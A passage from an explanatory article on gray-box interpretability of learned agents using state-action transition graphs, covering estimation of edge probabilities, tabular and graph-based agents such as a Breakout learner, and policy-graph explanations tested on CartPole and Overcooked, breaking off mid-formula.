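# Gray-box interpretability of learned agents through state-action transition graphs

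## What gray-box means for a learned agent

A learned agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, following a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Examples include a program that learned to play a video game and a language model that books flights by calling other software. The rule usually sits in a neural network, and nobody can tell what the agent will do next by reading the network's many thousands or billions of numbers. State-action transition graphs give testers a partial substitute. The tester draws a node for each situation the agent meets and an arrow for each action it takes there. Each arrow points to the situation that follows and is labeled with a probability. A person can read the graph and an algorithm can compute with it, though the network's inner workings stay hidden. This partial view is called gray-box, a term from software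 testing that has since acquired more than one meaning.

### What each tester knows

Software testers classify their methods by how much the tester knows about a program's internal structure. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *black box testing* assumes no knowledge of that structure, *gray box testing* assumes some, and *white box testing* assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge". A black-box tester supplies inputs and checks outputs, and a white-box tester reads the source code. A gray-box tester might have the design documents or a diagram of the program's states, but not the code.

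Fuzzing shows why a middle position between black-box and white-box is useful. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs, looking for crashes and security holes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) classifies fuzzers by how much each run reveals. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic and explores its states systematically, which takes much more computation per run. A gray-box fuzzer collects partial information that takes little computation to gather, typically a record of which code each run reached, and uses it to choose the next inputs. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) restates a known weakness of black-box fuzzing, which is that random changes to an input almost never satisfy a narrow condition in the code. For example, if a branch opens only when a four-byte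 field holds one particular value, a random guess at the field succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Manès and colleagues note that the borders are not always clear, since some black-box fuzzers collect a little information about their runs and white-box fuzzers often approximate. The useful idea for agents is that a gray-box fuzzer can search better than blindly by keeping a map of where execution has been, without a model of how the program works.

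### Gray by access and gray by model

In AI, the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box usually describe how much access someone has to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and analysing the outputs. White-box access is full access, which includes the weights (the network's learned parameters), the activations (the values its units take while it runs), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Gray-box access gives the auditor limited internal information, such as activations or sampling probabilities (the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs). Gray-box access varies in degree. The form closest to white-box, called "de facto white-box" access, lets an auditor run any process on the system but not copy its parameters.

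*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines gray-box access differently, for investigations after an incident. The investigator has logs, prompts and records of the agent's tool calls, but neither the base model's weights nor its training data. This is typically the position of a company that deploys another company's model. In the paper's invented example, a financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider can explain the cause with high confidence, the deploying company with medium confidence, and an outside regulator, who sees only outputs, with low confidence. Activation analysis is a white-box technique in this scheme but can count as gray-box for Casper and colleagues, so the term "gray-box access" does not by itself specify what a tester saw. The forensic definition matters a good deal for agents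 because a log of tool calls already provides most of the raw material for a transition graph.

The other meaning comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models from measurements of a running system. In this field, the term describes the model. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) says engineers derive white-box models from first principles and knowledge of the internals, while black-box models reproduce the input-output relationship without regard to internals, and gray-box models are a mixture of the two. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) calls a model black-box if it relies on measured data alone and gray-box if it also uses some other source of information.

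By that standard, a graph built by counting transitions in an agent's recorded runs looks black-box, or nearly so. It is gray-box because a person also decided which situations to treat as the same, or wrote down the rules the environment follows. The term is used more loosely for agents than in engineering, but the idea still applies. For an agent, gray-box means that the tester can see some of the network's internals, or has an explicit model of its behaviour, but lacks the full mechanism.

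A developer can have access to every weight of a network and still lack a model of how it works, so a graph adds something that access did not. An outsider with only recorded runs can also draw a graph. But unlike an activation, which is part of the agent, a graph is a claim about the agent and can be false. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations from black-box methods alone are often unreliable, and that the evaluators' choice of inputs biases the results. Both criticisms can apply to a graph drawn from recorded runs, even if it is called gray-box, and answering them requires checking the graph against the agent.

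### How an edge gets its probability

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in that state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It can be written as P(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A deep policy is a policy computed by a neural network. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) notes that when the agent cannot see the whole state, its policy maps a history of observations to an action. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

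The environment also needs a model, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a study of bridge-maintenance policies, lists the parts of an MDP: a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, a reward function, labels that mark states with properties such as "unsafe", and a transition function P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of landing in state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

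The probability on an edge of the graph is the product of the agent's part and the environment's part:

P(a, s'|s) = P(a|s) × P(s'|s, a)

Gross gives a toy MDP that is small enough to work through by hand. It has four states, 0 to 3. State 2 carries the label "goal" and state 3 the label "empty", and a run that enters either one stays there. In state 0 the agent can take action a0 or a1. State 1 offers only a0, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to "empty" with probability 0.2. Suppose an agent picks a0 in state 0 nine times out of ten (the policy is an invention for this example). The edges out of state 0 are then:

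| Action | Next state | Agent's choice | Environment's response | Edge probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| a0 | 2 (goal) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| a1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| a1 | 3 (empty) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The four numbers sum to 1. Adding the probabilities of edges that share a start and a destination, and dropping the action names, gives a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. In this chain, state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.67, to the goal with 0.27 and to "empty" with 0.06. The chain is enough for many calculations, but it combines the agent's decisions with the environment's randomness. A tester who wants to know which of the two caused a failure also needs the action names.

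Usually the tester knows neither factor and estimates the product by counting. Let n(s) be the number of recorded steps that start in state s, and n(s, a, s') the number of those in which the agent took action a and landed in s'. The estimate of the edge's probability is n(s, a, s') / n(s). According to *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015), the table of counts contains all the information needed to fit a Markov model, so the tester can discard the order of the transitions. This holds only if the process is Markov. An agent with memory can behave differently in the same state depending on what came before, and the counts don't record that dependence.

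Short records cause more obvious errors. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains*, Teodorescu (2009) generated ten observations from a four-state chain in which all sixteen transitions are possible. Ten observations contain nine transitions, and only six different ones occurred in the first sample. The estimated matrix has nine zeros, all of them wrong, and it gives the transition from state 3 to state 4 a probability of 1.00 when the true value is 0.75. State 1 appeared only as the last observation, so the sample had no transitions out of it, and by convention the estimate treats it as a state that the process never leaves. A tester who read this matrix as an agent's transition graph would wrongly conclude that the agent gets stuck in state 1.

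When more data can't be collected, Teodorescu suggests smoothing the estimates by adding a small positive amount to every entry and rescaling the row so that it sums to 1. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) achieves a similar effect by starting from a prior belief that every transition has a nonzero probability, then updating that belief with the data. The Bayesian estimate agrees with the plain count when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce, the probability assigned to an unseen edge is mostly the tester's assumption. That is still better than a zero, which looks like a finding that the transition cannot happen.

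### Merging states, and checking the result

Real agents rarely meet exactly the same concrete state twice, so states must be merged before counting. An abstraction function assigns each concrete state to an abstract state, a node that stands for many situations. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) calls this function a discretiser and builds it from yes-or-no statements about a cooking game, such as whether the agent is holding an onion. Ten such statements allow up to 1,024 abstract states and twenty allow over a million, so each extra statement spreads the same recordings over more nodes. Merging also affects what the probabilities mean. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the merged model by the abstraction and a weighting over the situations inside each node, which may come from whatever policy produced the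 data. A different policy can therefore change the edges even if the environment stays the same. Merging can also hide differences that matter to the agent.

Fidelity is how closely the graph's predictions match what the agent does. The natural way to test it is on runs that the tester left out of the counts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the term reliability and describe a trade-off with interpretability, because a more detailed description of states gives a human reader more information but leaves fewer observations for estimating each probability. A single fidelity score can also make a model look better than it is. In the toy example, a model that always predicts a0 in state 0 is right 90 percent of the time but misses every a1, the only action that leads directly to "empty".

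Coverage is the fraction of the states and transitions the agent can encounter that the graph or the tests have reached. A tester who has only traces generally doesn't know the denominator, because traces record only the situations that came up. A graph can have high fidelity on familiar runs and still have poor coverage, so a tester needs both numbers.

### Where the graph comes from and what it is for

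Testers get transition graphs from four sources, and these differ in what the tester must have and in what can go wrong.

- The policy is the graph. A tabular agent, which stores its choices state by state in a table, comes close to this. So do the controllers in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013), an older use of the term "policy graph": each node carries an action, each arc an observation, and the agent runs by walking along the arcs. The agent's side of the graph needs no estimating.
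- The tester estimates the graph from traces. The method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues needs no access to the agent's program, internal state or reward, only observations of states and actions. All the problems of counting and merging apply.
- The tester takes the graph from inside the network, by grouping its activations into a manageable number of nodes. This needs gray-box access in the sense of Casper and colleagues, or better.
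- The tester computes the graph from a known model of the environment. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that combines such a model with a trained policy. The tool obtains the network's action in each state the policy can reach and takes the probabilities from the model, so no sampling error enters. Whether the model matches the real environment is a separate matter.

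Whatever the source, a tester can find out that the graph is wrong only if it predicts something. For example, new runs can contradict the prediction that the agent takes a0 nine times in ten in state 0.

The tester also needs a quantity to compare with a requirement. Suppose the operator of the toy agent demands that at most 15 percent of runs end in "empty". The reach probability, the chance that a run ever arrives at a named state, is 0.06 + 0.67 × 0.2, or 19.4 percent, so the agent fails. If the agent chose a0 instead of a1, the probability would be 14 percent and it would pass, so the failure comes from one choice in one state. Model checking computes such answers by algorithm, even on graphs far too large to work through by hand. It cannot correct a wrong edge, so if the 0.06 is an artefact of counting, the 19.4 percent is inaccurate too.

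The tester also needs a guide to what the tests have not tried. Someone who watches twenty runs of the toy agent has a 29 percent chance of never seeing it go from state 0 straight to "empty". The graph would then lack that edge, but the tester could still see that a1, an action the environment allows, had been observed two or three times at most, perhaps never, and could aim the next run there.

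## An agent whose policy is itself a transition graph

A tabular agent stores its policy in a table with one row per state, not in a neural network. In Q-learning, a common version, each row holds an estimate of the future reward from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A tester who can read the table and knows how the environment responds can work out the whole transition graph.

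### Five states by hand

A hypothetical robot starts at S, enters a corridor C and heads for a goal G. The corridor floor is slippery, so the robot sometimes slides to the edge E of a pit P. There, its policy is to step back into the corridor, which usually works. The table fixes one action per state, so all the randomness comes from the environment.

| State | Where the policy leads | Chance that the run ends in the pit |
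| --- | --- | --- |
| S | C (always) | 2.4% |
| C | G (0.8) or E (0.2) | 2.4% |
| E | C (0.9) or P (0.1) | 12.2% |
| G | the run ends | 0% |
| P | the run ends | 100% |

The last column is the reach probability of the pit. Call it p from C and q from E. From C the robot can only reach the pit by way of E, so p = 0.2q. From E it either falls at once or returns to C and faces the same risk again, so q = 0.1 + 0.9p. Substituting gives

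p = 0.2(0.1 + 0.9p) = 0.02 + 0.18p

so p = 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4 percent, and q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.024, or 12.2 percent. S always leads to C and has the same risk as C.

A tester who multiplied only the probabilities along the direct path from C to the pit would get 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. The rest comes from the loop between C and E, because a robot that steps back to C can slide out to E again. The error grows as the loop becomes more likely. If C led to E half the time, the direct path would give 5 percent, but the correct answer would be 9.1 percent.

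The graph also has only one edge into the pit, from E. A railing there, or a safer action in E's row of the table, would remove the risk.

E needs the most testing, partly because ordinary runs rarely visit it. A thousand runs from S give about 1,220 observations of what happens after C, but only about 244 of what happens after E, and about 24 of those are falls. If the tester starts the runs at E, about one in eight ends in the pit, compared with one in 41 from S. These figures assume that the five states and their probabilities are correct, which is seldom certain with real records.

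### A graph learned from play

Kolonin built an agent that learns a graph and then acts by looking things up in it (*Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, 2026). He tested it on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. The maximum score is 864.

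A simple hand-written vision routine finds the ball and the paddle on the screen and passes only their horizontal positions to the agent. A state consists of these positions, the last action and any feedback just received. Each edge runs from a sequence of two consecutive states to the state that followed. A single state does not show which way the ball is moving, and Kolonin found that agents with single-state nodes could not reach high scores when they learned from scratch.

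Every edge carries a utility U and an evidence count C. The learning rule changes the utility by

dU = L(x · (y_t − y_{t−1}), E(a_{t−1}))

where y measures how well the agent's needs are satisfied, x gives the importance of each need, and E is the energy that the last action cost. For Breakout, Kolonin left out energy and gave equal weight to scoring points and keeping lives, so the update is simply the change in satisfaction, y_t − y_{t−1}.

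Q-learning passes reward back one step at a time, by computing an action's value from the value of the state that follows. Kolonin's global feedback rule updates utilities only when the agent destroys a brick or loses a life. It applies the same change in utility to every transition since the previous such event and increases their evidence counts. If the agent loses a life 40 steps after it last destroyed a brick, all 40 transitions lose utility, including any good ones. Over many games these errors should even out, since good transitions also occur in stretches that end well.

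To choose an action, the agent looks up its last two states, picks the recorded successor with the highest utility and performs the action stored with it. If the graph has no exact match, the agent uses the most similar recorded sequence, provided its cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) exceeds a threshold (0.9 by default). If no sequence qualifies, the agent acts at random.

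The similarity step makes the agent harder to interpret than a plain table. If only the ball and paddle positions are compared, a ball at column 60 with the paddle at column 80 has a similarity of 0.96 to the reverse arrangement. This is above the threshold, but the paddle has to move left in the first case and right in the second. The agent would use a closer match if the graph held one, but a tester still needs both the graph and the lookup rule to know what the agent will do.

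### Auditing, compression and verification

The evidence count shows how much experience a utility is based on. If each success adds one to an edge's utility and each failure subtracts one, a utility of 5 could come from five successes and no failures (a count of 5) or from 105 successes and 100 failures (a count of 205). An auditor can trace an action to its edge, see how often the agent had experienced that transition, and compare the alternatives the agent passed over. Kolonin suggests that linking the counts to system logs could make the model "fully auditable".

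The counts can also be used to compress the graph by deleting transitions that the agent has rarely experienced, but this could hide a rare failure from a tester. In the five-state example, a thousand runs contain about 24 transitions from E to P and more than 200 of every other kind. Deleting edges with counts below 50 would remove the only edge into the pit, so the computed risk would be zero even though the robot would still sometimes fall in.

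Kolonin's paper mentions auditing, compression, verification and validation as possible benefits, but it includes no experiments on them and doesn't report how many nodes or edges the learned graphs contain. It comes closest to testing compression in a search over settings, where Kolonin required one, two or three observations of a transition before the agent could use it. Requiring only one worked best, which doesn't support the idea that rare transitions are expendable.

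Verification would need edge probabilities, and dividing the evidence counts doesn't quite give them. The counts build up while the agent is still learning, so they mix its early, clumsy play with its current policy. A tester could avoid this by switching learning off, recording new games and counting again. The probability of reaching a lost life could then be calculated with the same kind of equations as for the pit. Kolonin switched learning off in one experiment, but only to measure scores.

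### How well it plays

That experiment began with a program that had the rules of Breakout built in and averaged 553 points over 100 games. Kolonin stored its play in a graph, and an agent that used the graph without further learning averaged 544, so a graph can hold a competent Breakout policy.

Learning a transition graph from scratch was much less reliable. Kolonin trained agents with 30 different random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) for 1,000 games each, and their average scores ranged from 3 to 30. In earlier runs without controlled seeds, most averages were between 15 and 60, though a few agents passed 400 within several hundred games and stayed above it.

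Kolonin compared the graph with neural agents that learn from pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde trained a later descendant, Rainbow-IQN, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Kolonin does not compare the graph with the improved DQN of 2015, which *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reimplemented.

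| Player | Input | Training frames | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | none | none | 1.2 |
| Expert human | screen | about two hours of play | 31 |
| Kolonin's graph, best runs with controlled seeds | ball and paddle positions | 30 million; 41 million | 120; 196 |
| DQN, 2013 | pixels | 10 million | 168 |
| Rainbow-IQN, 2019 | pixels | 50 million; 200 million | 122; 175 |
| DQN of 2015, reimplemented | pixels | 200 million | 339 |

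Kolonin concludes that, with some seeds, the graph learns from as few frames as the neural agents or fewer. The comparison with the 2013 DQN assumes 50 million training frames, but Mnih and colleagues report 10 million. Their agent chose an action only every fourth frame, so the 10 million may be choices rather than game frames. Even then, the total would be 40 million frames, which would put the DQN roughly level with the best graph from the runs with controlled seeds.

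The comparison with Rainbow-IQN is uneven because Toromanoff and colleagues made the game harder. In their version, the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the agent's choice, and the agent has to choose among all 18 actions of the Atari console. They added the random repeats because the emulator is otherwise deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a good sequence of moves. Kolonin's version has no random repeats. An agent that stores sequences of states seems well placed to benefit from their absence, though Kolonin did not test this.

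Giving the agent ball and paddle positions is also a large advantage. In results listed by Mnih and colleagues, an evolutionary method's best Breakout game scored 52 points with a hand-engineered object detector and 4 with pixel input. Kolonin acknowledges that the graph's preprocessing may be an unfair advantage.

Other neural agents have done far better from pixels. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an A3C agent reached a perfect Breakout score within 30 million frames, and Kolonin cites a score of 864 for MuZero (2020). With controlled seeds, the graph learner at its best is about as good as the 2013 neural agent. The few earlier runs that stayed above 400 did much better than that agent, but most runs scored far below it, and all of them relied on hand-made features.

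### Should testers insist on readable agents?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to training an opaque model and then fitting a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original only 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts well can rely on different features from the model it explains. A tester who wants to fix a fault also has two models to debug.

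By this argument, a policy graph fitted to a neural agent's recorded runs is an explanation and has these problems. Kolonin's graph avoids them because the agent chooses its actions from the graph itself, so a tester doesn't need to check whether a separate model matches the agent. The tester may still misjudge the environment or miss rare states.

Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models perform worse, at least for structured data with meaningful features. For example, US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted this about as accurately. Rudin argues that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably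 contains a simple one. Finding it can take heavy computation and domain expertise, which Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions justify.

The argument is weaker for agents, because Rudin's examples are mostly single predictions. *SPOT* (2025), on decision-tree policies, notes that an agent's choice in one state affects which states it meets later, so fitting a small tree to a fixed set of good decisions is not enough. Readable policies may still suit small problems. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) argues Rudin's case for mazes, using tree policies that are close to transition graphs. Each leaf repeats one action while a condition holds, and then the policy moves directly to the next leaf. But in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin's group wrote that it knew of no general method that made deep reinforcement learning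 both interpretable and high-performing.

The main reply to Rudin is that tables and graphs don't scale to rich observations. Mnih and colleagues treat every sequence of screens and actions as a separate state, and call it "totally impractical" to estimate values for each sequence separately, because nothing the agent learns about one carries over to another. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels in 128 colours, which allows far too many possible screens to list in a table. By contrast, a state made up of only two horizontal positions on a screen 160 pixels wide has at most 25,600 possible values.

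Kolonin's agent can use a graph because a person decided in advance that those two positions mattered. As a result, the graph omits the height of the ball and the remaining bricks. Breakout is simple enough for this to work. It's much less clear that anyone could write an equivalent routine for a robot with a camera or an agent that reads web pages. The 2021 survey makes a similar point about methods that need symbolic descriptions of the state.

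So the Breakout result supports Rudin's claim only where someone can supply meaningful features, a condition Rudin included in the claim. The result does not rebut the scaling reply for raw observations.

Even with good features, a graph can be too large to understand. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) counts a decision-tree policy as interpretable only if it is small enough for people to understand how it works. The five-state graph easily meets that standard. A graph built up over 41 million frames may not, but nobody can judge without knowing its size. A tester could still look up any single decision in it, but would probably need an algorithm to find an edge like the one into the pit.

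## Policy graphs built from recorded runs

When an agent's policy is a neural network, a tester has no stored graph to read and must build one from the agent's behaviour. The oldest way to do this is the policy graph. People write predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a situation, such as "the pole is falling to the left". A program translates recorded runs into those predicates and counts the transitions between them to estimate the edge probabilities. The graph is the kind of second model that Rudin distrusts, because it can differ from the agent's actual behaviour. Much of the later work on policy graphs tries to measure that difference.

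Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, proposed the method for robots that work alongside people. They pointed out that a co-worker who can read a robot's control code may still learn nothing useful about what the robot will do, especially if statistical methods produced the policy. They tried the method on controllers based on hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning.

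### Three questions

The graph can answer three types of question, and a program can phrase the answers in ordinary language because people wrote the predicates.

"What will you do when X?" asks about a set of states, for instance all those in which the pole is falling to the left. The program averages the agent's choices over that set, weighting each state by how often it occurred:

P(a|X) = Σ P(a|s) P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over the states s in X

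Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pole falls left near the middle of the track in 6 percent of recorded steps and near the left edge in 2 percent. The agent pushes left 90 percent of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. The answer for all steps where the pole falls left is then "push left, 80 percent". This average hides the even split near the edge, so a careful tester would ask about the edge separately.

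The query "When do you do action a?" returns the states in which a is the agent's most likely action. For example, an answer in Hayes and Shah's style might be that the robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part.

People usually ask "Why did you do a in state s?" when the action surprises them, and later papers phrase the question as "Why did you not do b?" To answer it, the program looks for states that differ from s in only a few predicates and in which the agent usually does b, then reports the differences. If the agent does b in a state that differs from s only in the position of the nearest soup, the program gives that position as the reason.

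Hayes and Shah report that such descriptions helped non-experts diagnose faults. A fault would show up as an answer that conflicts with what the person knows about the task, such as a description of a delivery robot releasing its gripper in states where it holds no part. Hayes and Shah also compared the generated sentences with ones written by human experts. That comparison can show that an explanation is sensible, but not that it is true of the agent.

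### Letting the graph act

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) wanted a test that did not depend on experts, so they built a second agent that chooses its actions from the graph and compared it with the original. They used CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A run succeeds if the pole stays up for 200 steps. They trained 105 deep Q-networks for 10,000 to 70,000 steps and recorded 2,000 runs of each.

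Climent and colleagues began with ten predicates describing whether the pole was falling, recovering or upright, where the cart was, and which way it was moving. The graph agent dropped the pole in a large share of runs. After watching the original agents, the researchers concluded that the networks had learned to hold the pole at a steady tilt by keeping the cart moving, and that none of the ten predicates could express this. They added two predicates, for a pole "stuck" to the left or the right, and the graph agent began to work.

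The published definitions don't quite support this account. They count a tilted pole as stuck only if its velocity is exactly zero, which should almost never happen, and as falling or recovering otherwise. The code may have used looser definitions. Either way, the surrogate exposed a problem in predicates that people had judged adequate.

Graph agents with twelve predicates succeeded in 78.16 percent of runs, and the original networks succeeded in 78.65 percent. An agent that randomly chose between the network's action and the graph's at each step succeeded in 72.95 percent. When random moves replaced the graph's actions, the rate fell to 5.54 percent, which indicates that the graph's actions were mostly compatible with the network's.

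The match was much weaker in individual runs. When Climent and colleagues started both agents from the same positions, the correlation between the two was only 0.26 for how far the cart moved on average, but 0.55 for the motion of the pole. They conclude that the graph roughly explains the general strategy but may not explain a particular run precisely.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking video game. Two agents share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and carry it to a service counter. The researchers used five kitchens that differ in how much the agents need each other.

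Ten predicates, most with several possible values, describe each situation: what the agent holds, what its partner holds, the state of the pot, the next move toward each of six kinds of object, and the compass direction of the partner. These allow 37,324,800 combinations. The graphs came from 1,500 games of at most 400 steps, or at most 600,000 steps, so they must contain fewer than 2 percent of the combinations, although many of the rest are physically impossible. When a graph agent meets a state missing from its graph, it uses a recorded state that differs in one predicate. If there is none, it acts at random.

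Domènech i Vila and colleagues built greedy graph agents, which always take the most frequent action, and stochastic ones, which sample actions at their recorded frequencies. In two kitchens, the greedy agents consistently scored higher than the originals. In a kitchen with narrow corridors, the greedy agents could not function, while the stochastic agents scored almost as well as the originals. The greedy agents may have failed because an agent that always makes the same move in the same abstract state can keep pushing against a blocked path, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They recommend stochastic graphs for explanations because these mirrored the original agents more consistently.

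Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues later published scores for the same game. Some of their agents had learned by playing with another learning agent, and others with a partner that imitated recorded human play. The graph agents almost certainly scored lower than the originals in most comparisons. The published differences are mostly negative, which would mean the opposite under the paper's own formula, but two of them are as large as the original pair's entire score, which is the difference a score of zero would produce.

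| Agent and kitchen | Original score | Points lost: basic predicates | With partner's held object | With partner's direction | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned with another learner, single room | 388 | 19 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Learned with human imitator, single room | 251 | 61 | 35 | 25 | 7 |
| Learned with another learner, divided kitchen | 395 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Learned with human imitator, divided kitchen | 108 | 108 | 108 | none | none |

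In the divided kitchen, one agent has to pass onions and dishes to the other over a counter. The graph of the agent trained with the human imitator was useless there until it recorded the partner's position, after which it matched the original agent. This shows that the agent's choices depend on where its partner stands. Domènech i Vila and colleagues also found that graph agents needed the partner's position in this kitchen. The third row of the table shows only a small loss without it, so the two papers agree only in part.

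### An instrument or a rival

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that this way of testing a model confuses two aims. Task performance is the right measure if the researcher wants a readable replacement for the network. If the researcher instead wants to keep the network and use the readable model as a "scientific instrument" for understanding it, the right measure is fidelity to the network. The two aims conflict wherever the network makes a mistake, because the model can either copy the mistake or correct it.

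Bewley adds that equal scores are weak evidence that two agents behave alike, since very different policies can earn the same reward. Small disagreements also compound, because one different action leads to a different next state, and the two agents gradually move into different parts of the environment. In an earlier experiment with decision trees that imitated car-driving policies, the largest trees matched more than 99.9 percent of the original actions on unseen data, but medium-sized trees avoided crashes about twice as well.

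Bewley's examples are trees and rule sets, but the argument also fits the results for policy graphs. In CartPole, the success rates differed by half a percentage point, although the carts moved quite differently. When the networks had 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the graph agents succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and the networks succeeded less often. Bewley would count this as a bad result if the aim is to understand the network, because a graph that plays better than the agent can hide the agent's weaknesses. The same applies to the greedy cooks that outscored their originals.

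Scores can be misleading when agents work in pairs. In a kitchen where each side had everything needed to make soup, the agent trained with the human imitator had learned nothing useful, and its partner did all the work. The pair still scored 102 points, and replacing the agent with its graph lowered the score by only 11 to 14 points. A tester who looked only at that small drop would wrongly think the graph had captured a competent cook.

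Still, poor scores were useful in both CartPole and the divided kitchen, where they led researchers to information that the predicates had left out. Compounding errors can also give a nearly correct graph a poor score, so a poor score doesn't prove that a predicate is missing. A good score is even weaker evidence. Testers can reasonably use the graph agent to look for gaps in the predicates, but they need another way to measure fidelity.

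A more direct measure is how well the graph predicts the original agent's moves. Domènech i Vila and colleagues computed the probability each graph gave to the agent's recorded games, and the graphs with the fewest predicates scored best. The measure scores predictions of the next action and the next state together, and a graph with fewer predicates has fewer next states to choose from, so a better score doesn't mean that the graph describes the agent better.

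Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues separate the two. They measure the uncertainty that remains about the agent's next action once the abstract state is known:

H_a = −Σ P(s) Σ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

A similar sum, H_w, measures the remaining uncertainty about how the environment responds. For the agent that learned with another learner in the single room, adding both facts about the partner lowered H_a from 1.68 to 1.43 bits and raised H_w from 0.44 to 1.02. So the larger graph was more informative about the agent, even though the total uncertainty went up. But 1.43 bits is still as much uncertainty as an even choice among about 2.7 of the game's six actions. Some of that uncertainty may come from the agent's own randomness, which no predicate could remove.

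H_a also weights every decision equally. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light that is rewarded for going up on green and penalised for going up on red. Green is rare, and on red the agent chooses at random among the three harmless moves. A graph that merges green with yellow loses the one distinction on which the reward depends. It still gets a better entropy score than a graph that merges red with yellow, because mistakes about a rare state hardly affect an average.

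### Adding hypothetical goals

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ask the tester to propose goals, which they call desires, to take account of which decisions matter. Each desire pairs a set of states S_d with an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in those states. The desire to serve soup, for example, pairs all states in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter with the action "interact". A desire is a guess about the agent's behaviour that the recorded runs may contradict, and the term does not imply that the program wants anything.

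A first check is to measure how often the agent is in S_d and how often it takes a_d when it is there. In the kitchen where the partner did all the work, the other agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires, a failure that could be seen in the graph but not in the pair's score.

An agent spends most of its time on the way to somewhere, so these numbers leave most steps unexplained. The intention for a desire d in state s fills the gap. It is the probability that the agent will eventually fulfil d, starting from s:

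I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum runs over all paths p that lead from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities P(a, s'|s) along p. Intention is therefore a reach probability, like the robot's chance of ending in the pit, except that the final event is an action.

Loops can make the number of paths infinite, so the program works backwards from S_d and passes each state's value to its predecessors. It stops following a contribution once that falls below a small cutoff, usually 0.0001. A small invented case shows the arithmetic. An agent with soup stands in state A, one step from the counter. With probability 0.9 it moves to state B, facing the counter, and otherwise it puts the soup down and never serves it. In B it serves with probability 0.8 and otherwise steps back to A. Then

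I(A) = 0.9 × I(B)

I(B) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I(A)

which gives I(B) = 0.8 / 0.82, or 98 percent, and I(A) = 88 percent.

The tester then picks a commitment threshold C and attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Two scores describe the result. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in such states. Reliability is the average intention over that time:

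interpretability = Σ P(s), reliability = Σ I_d(s) P(s) / Σ P(s), summed over states with I_d(s) ≥ C

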